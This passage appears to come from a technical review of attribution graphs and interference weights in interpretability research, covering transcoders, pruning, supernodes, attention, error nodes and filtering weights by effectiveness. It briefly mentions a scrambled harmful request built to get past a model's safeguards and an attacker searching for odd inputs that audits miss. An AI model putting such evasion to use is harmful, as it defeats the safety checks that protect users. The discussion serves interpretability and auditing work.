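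Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's public models at the time. The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on average, and an error of 21.7 per cent.

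The replacement model built from the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on about 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was deliberately hard, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, a small error at one layer distorts the input to the next, and the errors accumulate. A graph of a replacement model that often predicts a different token would be a poor guide to the original.

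### Forcing a match on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they measure the transcoder's error and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the denominators that rescale the residual stream before each layer, at the values the original model computed. The local replacement model then reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly.

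*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same algorithm, points out that the match holds only for the given input, since the error terms are specific to that input. The match also isn't evidence that the transcoder approximates the MLPs well. A transcoder that always predicted zero would match just as exactly, because the error terms would then equal the MLP outputs.

Freezing makes the graph easy to calculate. The only non-linear step left is the one that turns each feature's input into its activation, so that input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source s to a target t is the edge between them:

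edge(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, which sums every linear route from what s writes to what t reads. At a single token position, part of the weight comes directly through the residual stream and is the same on every prompt. Between positions, all of it comes through attention heads. Suppose a feature with activation 3 on an early word reaches a feature on the last word through two heads. The first head gives the early word half its attention and would add 4 to the weight at full attention, so it adds 2. The second gives the early word a tenth of its attention and would add −5 at full attention, so it adds −0.5. The weight is 1.5, and the edge is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. If the heads had attended elsewhere, the edge would be zero, but no node or edge in the graph represents why they attended where they did.

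The graph's nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the transcoder's errors. Each error node represents the part of a layer's output that the transcoder did not reproduce. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter in the right position in the acronym, and these feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, an effect the method cannot trace.

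### Pruning by influence

To decide which nodes and edges to keep, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output over all paths. They put the edges into a matrix with one row per target, replace every entry with its absolute value, and divide each row by its total so that a node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the result, the influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

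where I is the identity matrix. A contains the paths of one step, A² those of two steps, and so on, with the strength of each path equal to the product of its edges. The entry of B for an output token and a node is the total strength of all paths from that node to that token. When a graph has several output tokens, the algorithm weights each by its probability.

The algorithm then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80 per cent of the total influence of all nodes. It scores each edge between the remaining nodes by multiplying the edge's share of the target's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98 per cent of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Like the global threshold in network science, neither is based on a null model.

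Taking absolute values discards cancellation. Suppose feature P is the only input to features Q and R. Q adds 6 to the output's logit, R subtracts 5, and an unrelated feature S adds 3. The logit is 4. Deleting P silences both Q and R and changes the logit by 1, whereas deleting S changes it by 3. But the absolute inputs to the logit are 6, 5 and 3, or 43, 36 and 21 per cent, and P gets credit for both of its routes:

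| Feature | Influence score | Change in the logit if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.79 | 1 |
| Q | 0.43 | 6 |
| R | 0.36 | 5 |
| S | 0.21 | 3 |

The scores add up to 1.79. P and Q make up 68 per cent of that, and adding R would take the share past 80 per cent, so the algorithm keeps only P and Q. The pruned graph shows P promoting the answer through Q. It omits the route through R, which nearly cancels that effect, and S, which matters more than P. With thousands of nodes, pruning is much less crude, but the score still measures how much activity passes through a node rather than the node's net effect.

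One advantage of ranking by absolute value is that a reader may notice when two strong inputs cancel each other, because both rank high. A procedure that deletes edges for as long as the output stays the same would remove both.

Pruning typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues report how four node thresholds affect the graph for another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA". The completeness score in the table is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining nodes account for, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

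| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, and pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12. Pruning will preserve a mechanism that works through a few strong features, but it might remove one spread over a hundred weak features, even if together they contribute as much as one strong feature.

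Many graphs are still large after pruning, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and they grow with the prompt. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe transcoder graphs as typically restricted to short prompts. They wanted to explain errors on realistic tasks, including agent transcripts that average about 12,400 tokens, so they did not use features. Their nodes are the model's whole internal state at a token and layer, and their edges come from relevance propagation, which passes a score for the wrong answer backwards through the layers. These graphs were informative for some errors but not all.

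### How much of the answer passes through features

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much of errors. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the definitions. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a token embedding or an error node, so the influences of these two kinds of node add up to 1. The replacement score is the embeddings' part:

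replacement = Σₑ B(output, e), summed over the embeddings e

It measures how much of the influence on the output runs all the way from the prompt through features. The completeness score takes each node v separately, finds the fraction f(v) of its input that comes from anything other than error nodes, and averages these fractions:

completeness = Σᵥ B(output, v) f(v) / Σᵥ B(output, v)

The output itself has a weight of one. A node with one large error among its inputs still gets partial credit for its other inputs, so completeness is usually higher.

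Ameisen and colleagues' representative example, a graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Repeated losses would produce most of this gap. If every node drew 80 per cent of its input from non-error nodes, 64 per cent of the influence would remain after two steps and 51 per cent after three. A graph for the same prompt that used a separate transcoder for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

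Zhuo and colleagues report averages of 0.902 and 0.617 over 100 prompts for the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. They also show that a replacement score can be high even when the features reconstruct the MLP outputs poorly. When they compared several ways of deciding which features are active, the version that left the most variance in the MLP outputs unexplained (32 per cent) had the second-highest replacement score (0.589). It activated 452 features per token, while the closest alternatives activated 360 or fewer, and Zhuo and colleagues attribute its score to the extra paths that those features provide. Both scores describe the local replacement model. A perfect score would mean that this model has no error nodes, but its features might still not do what the original MLPs do.

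### Supernodes

Published diagrams are even simpler than the pruned graphs, because researchers merge features with similar roles into supernodes. In the "DAG" graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for an acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues draw the three as one box. They group features by hand because they found no automatic method that covered all the cases they needed.

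The edge from one supernode to another is a weighted average:

edge(S→T) = Σₜ eₜ · (Σₛ A′(t, s)) / Σₜ eₜ

Here s runs over the features in S and t over those in T, A′(t, s) is the normalised edge from s to t, and eₜ is the fraction of t's input from outside T. An average summarises a group fairly only if its members behave alike. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction, but they leave readers to check that the groupings are sensible. They also do not score the finished diagrams, because these omit necessary but dull features, such as one that detects a maths problem.

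Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, scored one such diagram, which explains how Google's Gemma 2 2B completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person had grouped 21 features into five supernodes, and the result scored 0.70 for completeness but only 0.30 for replacement. Birardi and Paulo's own method uses rules to group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. It placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight supernodes and scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement.

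They then tested both groupings by intervention. Starting from a prompt about a city in another state, they suppressed the supernodes for that state, amplified those for Texas, and checked whether the model now answered "Austin". Of the 49 states tested, their own supernodes for Texas worked for 40, the hand-made ones for 38, and random features from the same layers for none. Attention could change in response to the intervention, which made the test harder to pass. Counting a state as a success if any of several combinations of supernodes and strengths worked made it easier, but the random features had the same advantage.

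So 21 features switched the answer almost as reliably as a much larger set, although most of the influence in the graph ran outside them. When Birardi and Paulo ignored the groups and chose features purely by their influence scores, the swap worked for at most 6 of the 49 states, even with up to 2.9 times as much total influence. The pruning algorithm ranks by influence, which was a poor guide here to which features determine the answer. Birardi and Paulo's own grouping redirected 72.8 per cent of all swaps between state capitals and 77.8 per cent between book authors, but only 41.7 per cent between company founders and 18.9 per cent between painters.

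### Choices made through attention

Lowering the pruning threshold would restore pruned edges. Other edges are missing even from the full graph because the method cannot represent them.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it correctly answered B. In the attribution graph, the edges into the answer come from the letter B in the list of options and from a feature that is active on the text after it. These edges are real, since the model does copy the letter from there, but they do not explain why it copied B rather than A or C. Further experiments revealed three features that are active on correct answers and play a crucial role. Their most important connections are hidden edges, because they run to the attention patterns, which the graph treats as constants. Ameisen and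 colleagues found many prompts on which this makes the graphs "essentially useless".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method four months later. Before a head divides up its attention, it gives each pair of positions a score

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the position that is looking for information, x_k is the stream at a position it might look at, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. If each stream is a sum of features, a bias and an error, the score splits into one term for each pair of components. A large term might pair "expecting a name" at one position with "name of an aunt or uncle" at the other. The cost is the number of pairs. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 for every head.

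Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge. This is impractical in the original graphs because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. For this calculation, they therefore replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, dictionaries that reconstruct their own input activations, trained on the residual stream at every layer so that each edge spans a single layer. However, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may describe only what happens very close to the given prompt.

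In the multiple-choice case, the heads that copy B favour correct answers in any context, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. These findings filled in the missing step, but Kamath and colleagues could not work out the step before it, how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscure the inputs from the question.

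Attention can also account for the whole difference between a model's answers to two prompts. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Tracing back from either answer leads to a varying mix of mostly generic features on the word "banana", which do not explain why the answers are opposite. The difference comes from two sets of attention heads. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits the fruit, the other attends to it when the colour does not fit, and each contributes to a different answer. Changing yellow to red only in the inputs that determine where these heads attend was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". A graph that adds all heads together would show similar edges for both prompts.

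A third example is a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The original graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle cue, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required altering between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, because later heads compensated for the altered ones. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

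Splitting a position's attention score into parts does not fully explain why a head attends to it, because the head's attention also depends on the scores of the other positions. For example, a head may attend to option B mainly because option C scored badly. The scores for all positions are available, but a researcher has to search them by hand.

Other work tries to simplify attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that it has far fewer active attention connections. On ten pruned attribution graphs, 90 per cent of an average edge then ran through 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than before. Those graphs describe the retrained model, which may not compute in the same way as the original. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention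 layers with sparse substitutes, much as transcoders replace MLPs, and recovers a circuit for repeating earlier text in a two-layer model too weak to show much else. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which heads compare positions into a few interpretable parts, including some for categories of meaning.

### Error nodes

Features carry most of the influence on typical text but may carry almost none on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues examined Haiku's refusal of a harmful request that someone had scrambled to get past the model's safeguards. In the graph, features related to refusal are active where the model begins its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph does not show what the model must have recognised in those words.

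Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a transcoder is likely to predict the model's activity badly on text unlike its training data. Average scores on ordinary prompts are therefore a poor predictor of how complete a graph will be for an unusual one. The graph omits every connection that leads into an error node, and enlarging the transcoder reduces the errors only on the kinds of text it is trained on.

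### Features that stay silent

A feature with an activation of zero contributes nothing, so the graph omits it, even when its inactivity helps explain the model's answer. In Haiku, features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. This suppression is part of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the graph shows neither the suppressed features nor the edges that suppress them.

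Leaving out inactive features matters most for hallucination. When a model invents facts about an unfamiliar person, researchers need to explain why its "can't answer" features failed to activate, and a graph of active features cannot show this. Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as an invented "Michael Batkin", and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works only if a researcher already suspects what is missing. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and few of them are inactive for an interesting reason. They suggest looking for features that a single ablation would switch on.

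In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in image generators. Their graphs can start from an inactive feature, though the researcher still has to choose which one. This is possible because they decompose the feature's input before the activation function, and that input has a value even if it is negative and the feature never fires.

In FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model, a suppressor feature responds to the word "dog" and has many negative edges to later nodes in the graph of a cat feature. Reversing its effect on 36 images of dogs never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features instead removed the dog from 29 images, but a cat appeared in only one. Doing both at once turned the dog into a cat in 13 of the 36. Someone who tested only the suppressor would have concluded that its edges do nothing. The combined test used weaker settings than the separate ones,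 so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, although weaker settings should have made a cat less likely.

### Testing a graph against the model

An attribution graph is a set of predictions about the local replacement model. To test whether these predictions hold for the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how the later features changed. They compared these changes with the graph's influence score for each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely, was 0.72. Influence also predicted the effect of an ablation on the output better than direct edges or activations did. The test ranks absolute values, so it does not check the size or sign of an effect.

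Some of this agreement comes from how the test works. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so an experimenter has to choose a range of layers in which to change it. Within that range, Ameisen and colleagues hold the MLP outputs at values calculated in advance, and they keep attention frozen throughout. Suppose P has an activation of 3 and a weight of 2 to Q, so the edge is 6. If the range reaches Q's layer, nothing between the two can react, and setting P to zero must lower Q's input by 6, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. If the range stops earlier, the layers in between can respond, but the direct effect remains. Ameisen and colleagues say that such edges are "nearly forced" to pass.

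If the graph shows P exciting Q and Q exciting R, ablating P is almost certain to change Q, so it is more informative to check whether R changes too. The correlation test covered the ablated feature's own layer and the next two, so the figure of 0.72 combines nearby pairs that were almost bound to agree with distant pairs that might not have.

A broader test compared the effects of the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, layer by layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew with every layer. Errors in the size of the effects grew much faster than errors in their direction, possibly because the local replacement model lacks the rescaling that limits the size of changes. Larger transcoders did slightly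 worse, even though they reconstruct the model's activity better.

The experiments behind the individual case studies test the graphs less strictly. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole supernode together and report the range of layers with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often doesn't change the answer, so they reverse the features instead, sometimes at several times their original strength. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, reversing the features for a final 6 makes it answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the model answers 91. The results support the broad division into one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size, but not the details.

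Mazur and colleagues ran a stricter version of the correlation test on image generators. For each graph, they took the 30 most influential features, removed each in turn from the original model at a single position, and measured the effect on the other 29. They froze nothing, so attention and every later layer could change in response.

| Model | Graphs or prompts | Attention during the test | Mean Spearman correlation |
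|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues' language model | 20 | Frozen | 0.72 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], image features | 51 | Free | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], text features | 35 | Free | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 80 | Free | 0.62 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80 | Free | 0.58 |

The results for image features are close to the language model's even though the test was harder, but the two procedures differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. Individual results also varied widely around the averages, with correlations for single graphs of FLUX.1[schnell] ranging from 0.32 to 0.90. Pairs of features with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in their actual effects. A high rank in the graph is therefore decent evidence that a connection matters, but poor evidence of the size of its effect.

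These graphs are also less complete for images than for text. Mazur and colleagues used the same pruning thresholds of 80 and 98 per cent, but never pruned error nodes. On average, features supplied 84 per cent of the input to text targets but 46 per cent of the input to image targets, where error nodes supplied 30 per cent. Mazur and colleagues also added together a feature's effects at all positions in the image, so a feature with a positive effect on the target at one position and a negative effect at another can have a small edge.

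Both correlation tests use only pairs of features already in the graph, so they cannot detect a connection to an inactive feature or one hidden in an error node. They can reveal a spurious edge, or a strong effect between two features connected only by a weak path. Ameisen and colleagues found few such effects. Connections through attention patterns could affect the results for the image models, but not for the language model, where the test froze the same patterns that were frozen to build the graph.

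## Weights between features: large connections that do no work

An attribution graph describes a single prompt. Researchers who want to know how features interact in general need connections that hold on every prompt. The weights between features are fixed across prompts, but many of them contribute nothing to the computation, and some of the largest connect features that never occur together. A graph of one prompt leaves such weights out. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) give this as their main reason for studying single-prompt graphs.

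### Why nearly every pair of features has a weight

A feature of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers, so Ameisen and colleagues calculate its virtual weight to a later feature by adding up everything it writes before the later feature reads:

V(s→t) = (Σₗ d(s→l)) · e(t), summed over the layers l from the source's layer to the one before the target's

where d(s→l) is the vector that the source feature s writes to layer l, and e(t) is the vector that the target feature t reads. This version leaves out routes through attention heads, which vary from prompt to prompt.

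The weight is zero only if the two vectors are exactly perpendicular. A stream with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a dictionary has many times more features than that. So even a dictionary of exactly the right features would have unwanted weights between them.

In the earlier example, three features share two dimensions in a network that only has to pass each feature to its own output. The ideal weights are 1 from each feature to its own output and 0 to the other two, but the actual weights are 1 and −½, so six of the nine connections are unwanted. Training cannot set all six to zero, because a matrix that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2 and the ideal matrix has rank 3. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition. An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists for this reason and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

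Interference weights can be large because, among so many pairs of features, chance alone will produce some extreme values, as it does among thousands of projected edges. In a stream of 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.03, but the largest among a trillion pairs would be about 0.2. The 10 million features of the largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model form about 50 trillion pairs. Trained directions aren't random, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the problem.

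### In what sense these weights are real

An interference weight describes the network accurately. Switching on the source feature would change the target's input by the amount the weight predicts. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

On ordinary text, the connection contributes nothing or makes the predictions worse. The weight is therefore not part of the algorithm that the network learned, and an edge based on it is spurious in a summary graph. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposes that trained networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparse networks whose features do not interfere. On this view, interference weights are noise from compressing the larger network into the smaller one.

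It is unsettled whether a safety audit can ignore interference weights. Olah and colleagues think these weights likely matter much less for alignment than the real ones do, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. An attacker who searches for strange inputs might find one that activates two features that are never active together in ordinary text, and a graph without interference weights would not show the resulting interaction.

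Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. The first is the difference between a model's weight and the weight it would ideally have without superposition. Under the second, a weight is interference if deleting it does not raise the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises. If the ideal weight is 1 and the model's weight is 0.8, the interference is −0.2 under the first definition. Under the second, none of the weight is interference, because the model does worse without it. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply to a large model, since the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features.

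### Unused weights in an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues looked for interference in their 18-layer model. They sampled 1,000 features that were active on addition prompts and appeared in the pruned attribution graphs, with equal numbers from each layer. They computed all the virtual weights into and out of these features, and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

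Most of the smallest weights joined features that were never active together. So did many large negative weights, but some of these could be working inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably switches another off is never active alongside it. Inhibition can't explain the same pattern in large positive weights. Even above the 99.9999th percentile (the largest one in a million), a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

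Ameisen and colleagues call this suggestive rather than conclusive, because their sample may have missed the tokens on which these weights matter. The risk is greatest for rare features. Two unrelated features that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together once or twice in 150 million tokens. If each fires on one token in 100,000, they would almost certainly never fire together in a sample of that size.

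### Correcting weights for co-activation

In the same model, many of the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by a statistic of how the two features are active together. The first version, expected residual attribution (ERA), is a quantity that Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed:

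ERA(i→j) = E[1(aⱼ > 0) · aᵢ] · V(i→j)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the source and the target, 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over a large sample of tokens. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) counts tokens in proportion to the target's activation, because weak activations are often polysemantic:

TWERA(i→j) = (E[aⱼ aᵢ] / E[aⱼ]) · V(i→j)

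Suppose the target is active on two tokens out of 100. On the first, the target's activation is 10 and the source's is 4. On the second, the target's is 0.5 and the source's is 8. ERA multiplies the virtual weight by (4 + 8)/100 = 0.12, and most of that comes from the second token, where the target is barely active. TWERA multiplies it by (40 + 4)/10.5 ≈ 4.2, which is close to the source's activation on the first token, where the target is much more active.

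If two features are never active together, both measures are zero, no matter how large the weight between the features is. Ranking the game feature's connections by TWERA removed many connections to unrelated concepts and kept sensible ones, such as the connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

But TWERA can also rank tiny weights highly. A virtual weight of 0.01 gets a TWERA of 0.4 if the source's activation averages 40 when the target fires. A weight of 1 gets only 0.2 if that average is 0.2, so it ranks lower despite being a hundred times larger. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small weights with strong TWERA values. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, point out that this makes the results sensitive to the choice of text. TWERA also brings back the common-cause problem of projected networks, since two features that both respond to legal documents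 will have a high TWERA even if the connection between them is negligible.

Both measures also miss inhibition. If a source always keeps its target off, aᵢaⱼ is zero on every token, and the stronger the inhibition, the less of it the measures capture. They probably miss the connections through which features for familiar people suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features. Ranking connections by ERA or TWERA instead of raw weights therefore produces a graph with fewer spurious edges, but the graph will miss edges wherever one feature reliably suppresses another.

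Golimblevskaia and colleagues use weights rather than co-activation statistics to describe features. They keep a connection from an earlier feature only if its weight is at least three standard deviations from the average, and use it to find words that might activate the later feature. If the weights followed a normal distribution, about 20 of 16,000 earlier features would pass this test by chance. They therefore run the model on each candidate word and discard those that do not activate the feature. This check works for features that respond to particular words, but not for features that depend on context.

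Another remedy is to study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues restricted their analysis to features active on two-digit addition (2,931 in the 18-layer model) and found that most connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed features for numbers ending in 5. Features for one narrow task can often be active together, so fewer of the weights between them go unused.

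TWERA is still in use despite its faults. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes ten groups of three to five features that look alike. Only one feature in each group changes the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to identify it. A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing gives 0.5. Claude's average score was 0.457 when it had only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and 0.381 when it also had the later features with the highest TWERA. One feature seemed to be about the word "green" but fed features for hexadecimal colour codes. Suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green but not its answer about the colour of grass. Ten groups are a small sample, and even the better score is closer to guessing than to perfect.

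### Comparing the corrections where the answer is known

These measures can be checked in toy networks, where the real weights are known. Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate y = ReLU(Ax + v), where A contains the ideal weights. They forced 128 features through 16 dimensions, which produced 16,384 virtual weights, but only about 205 entries of A are nonzero. The real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

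Training a network twice can help distinguish real weights from interference weights. In a simpler toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the real weights were clearly positive in two runs with different random seeds, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the 128-feature model with one small change and tested more methods on it. The paper's own method learns a ranking of the weights by training a mask that keeps only the top k, with a new random k at every step. This method and a gradient-based one recovered the known weights far better than raw weights, ERA, TWERA or co-activation frequency did. Keeping only a subset of the weights, chosen by the learned ranking, also gave a lower loss than the complete network, as one would expect if some of the weights are harmful.

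Arora and colleagues also object to judging weights one at a time. If two interference weights cancel each other, deleting either one makes the predictions worse, so each looks useful, even though deleting both changes nothing. Their method deletes many weights together, so it can show that such a pair is unnecessary.

### A small transformer with every connection written out

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a network trained on real text. Their transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They left out the usual rescaling of the stream, so that every route through the model is a fixed product of matrices. They also trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the MLP and kept the transcoder's errors as a separate correction.

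The model has 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), 4,096 features, 4,096 output logits and four attention heads. Giving each pair its own weight produces six families:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits through attention | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features through attention | 83.9 million |
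| Pairs of inputs that set the attention scores | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million weights in total, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. Using all of them, plus the correction for the transcoder's errors, reproduces the original model's output exactly.

Turner and colleagues give the example of the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest weight from "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make the predictions worse, and they see no reason for it to be large if training could have set each virtual weight separately. It doesn't depend on the transcoder, because both of its ends are tokens. They believe this is the first interference weight anyone has demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

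### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a lists the amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts across the vocabulary, with each token counted according to its probability p. Variance is the right measure because adding the same amount to every logit would not change the probabilities. The formula, which uses a quantity called the Fisher information, estimates how far the output would move if the weight were zero. For a weight that leads directly to one logit j, it becomes

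effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the source's activation. With s = 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, which is 10,000 times as much. A large weight can thus be ineffective simply because other routes have already made its target implausible.

For each weight into a feature, Turner and colleagues recalculate the feature's activation without that weight. This detects inhibition that switches a feature off, which ERA and TWERA miss.

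Helpfulness is the average change in loss when a researcher deletes the weight. For a weight to logit j, the change on one token is

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if j is the correct next token, and the logarithm alone if it is not

If a weight is 2, its source activation is 1 and the probability pⱼ is 0.1, deleting the weight lowers the loss by 0.09 when j is wrong and raises it by 1.91 when j is right. The weight therefore helps overall if j is right more than about 4.5 per cent of the time. For "IN" and "utions", j is never right, so the weight is harmful.

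That weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second, behind "T". The top entries are then plausible upper-case continuations.

Raw weights are more reliable for some features. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text lead to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, as expected, and ranking by effectiveness barely changes the list. A feature for word endings in French and other European languages has large weights to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed with the helpful ones near the top.

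Large weights can cancel, as they do for a feature that fires on line breaks in code. Its largest positive weights from the inputs come from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount, so the feature depends little on where a token is in the text. The most effective weights include negative ones from spaces and other blank characters. Attention provides similar input on blank characters and line breaks, and the negative weights stop the feature from firing on the blanks.

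### How much filtering can remove

To see how effectiveness relates to helpfulness across the whole model, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from the six families. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The larger a harmful weight's effect, the more strongly training pushes to correct it.

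They then deleted weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on unseen text. The complete model has a loss of 3.38 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 8.32.

| Weights kept | Number | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30 per cent | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15 per cent | 50 million | 0.070 |

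Deleting 85 per cent of the weights loses only about 1.4 per cent of the model's improvement over uniform guessing. Deleting the smallest weights first does far worse. But the remaining 50 million connections are still far too many for anyone to read, and keeping only 1 per cent of the weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, makes the loss much higher.

Turner and colleagues estimated how many weights are helpful, to see whether a better score could remove more of them. They measured helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens, and 47.6 per cent had a positive average. This figure is weak evidence on its own, because weights with no real effect would also come out positive about half the time. When they counted only weights whose average helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, tens of per cent were still helpful, though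 many of those effects are tiny.

Weighting by the size of the benefit gives a more encouraging estimate. About 2.4 per cent of the weights in the sample account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent account for 99 per cent. In the full model, 2.4 per cent would be about 8 million weights. This estimate is based on fewer than 200 sampled weights, and it assumes that their effects still add up when a researcher deletes many others.

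Turner and colleagues doubt that any other score would do much better, because 13.6 per cent is close to the 15 per cent that the effectiveness score can already reach with modest harm. They conclude that the problem is the choice of nodes. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end a word promotes each of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With one node for "a word has ended" and another for "a new word begins", it takes 2,001. No filter could produce this simpler graph by deleting weights between tokens, because the graph needs two additional nodes.

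### Which nodes would be better

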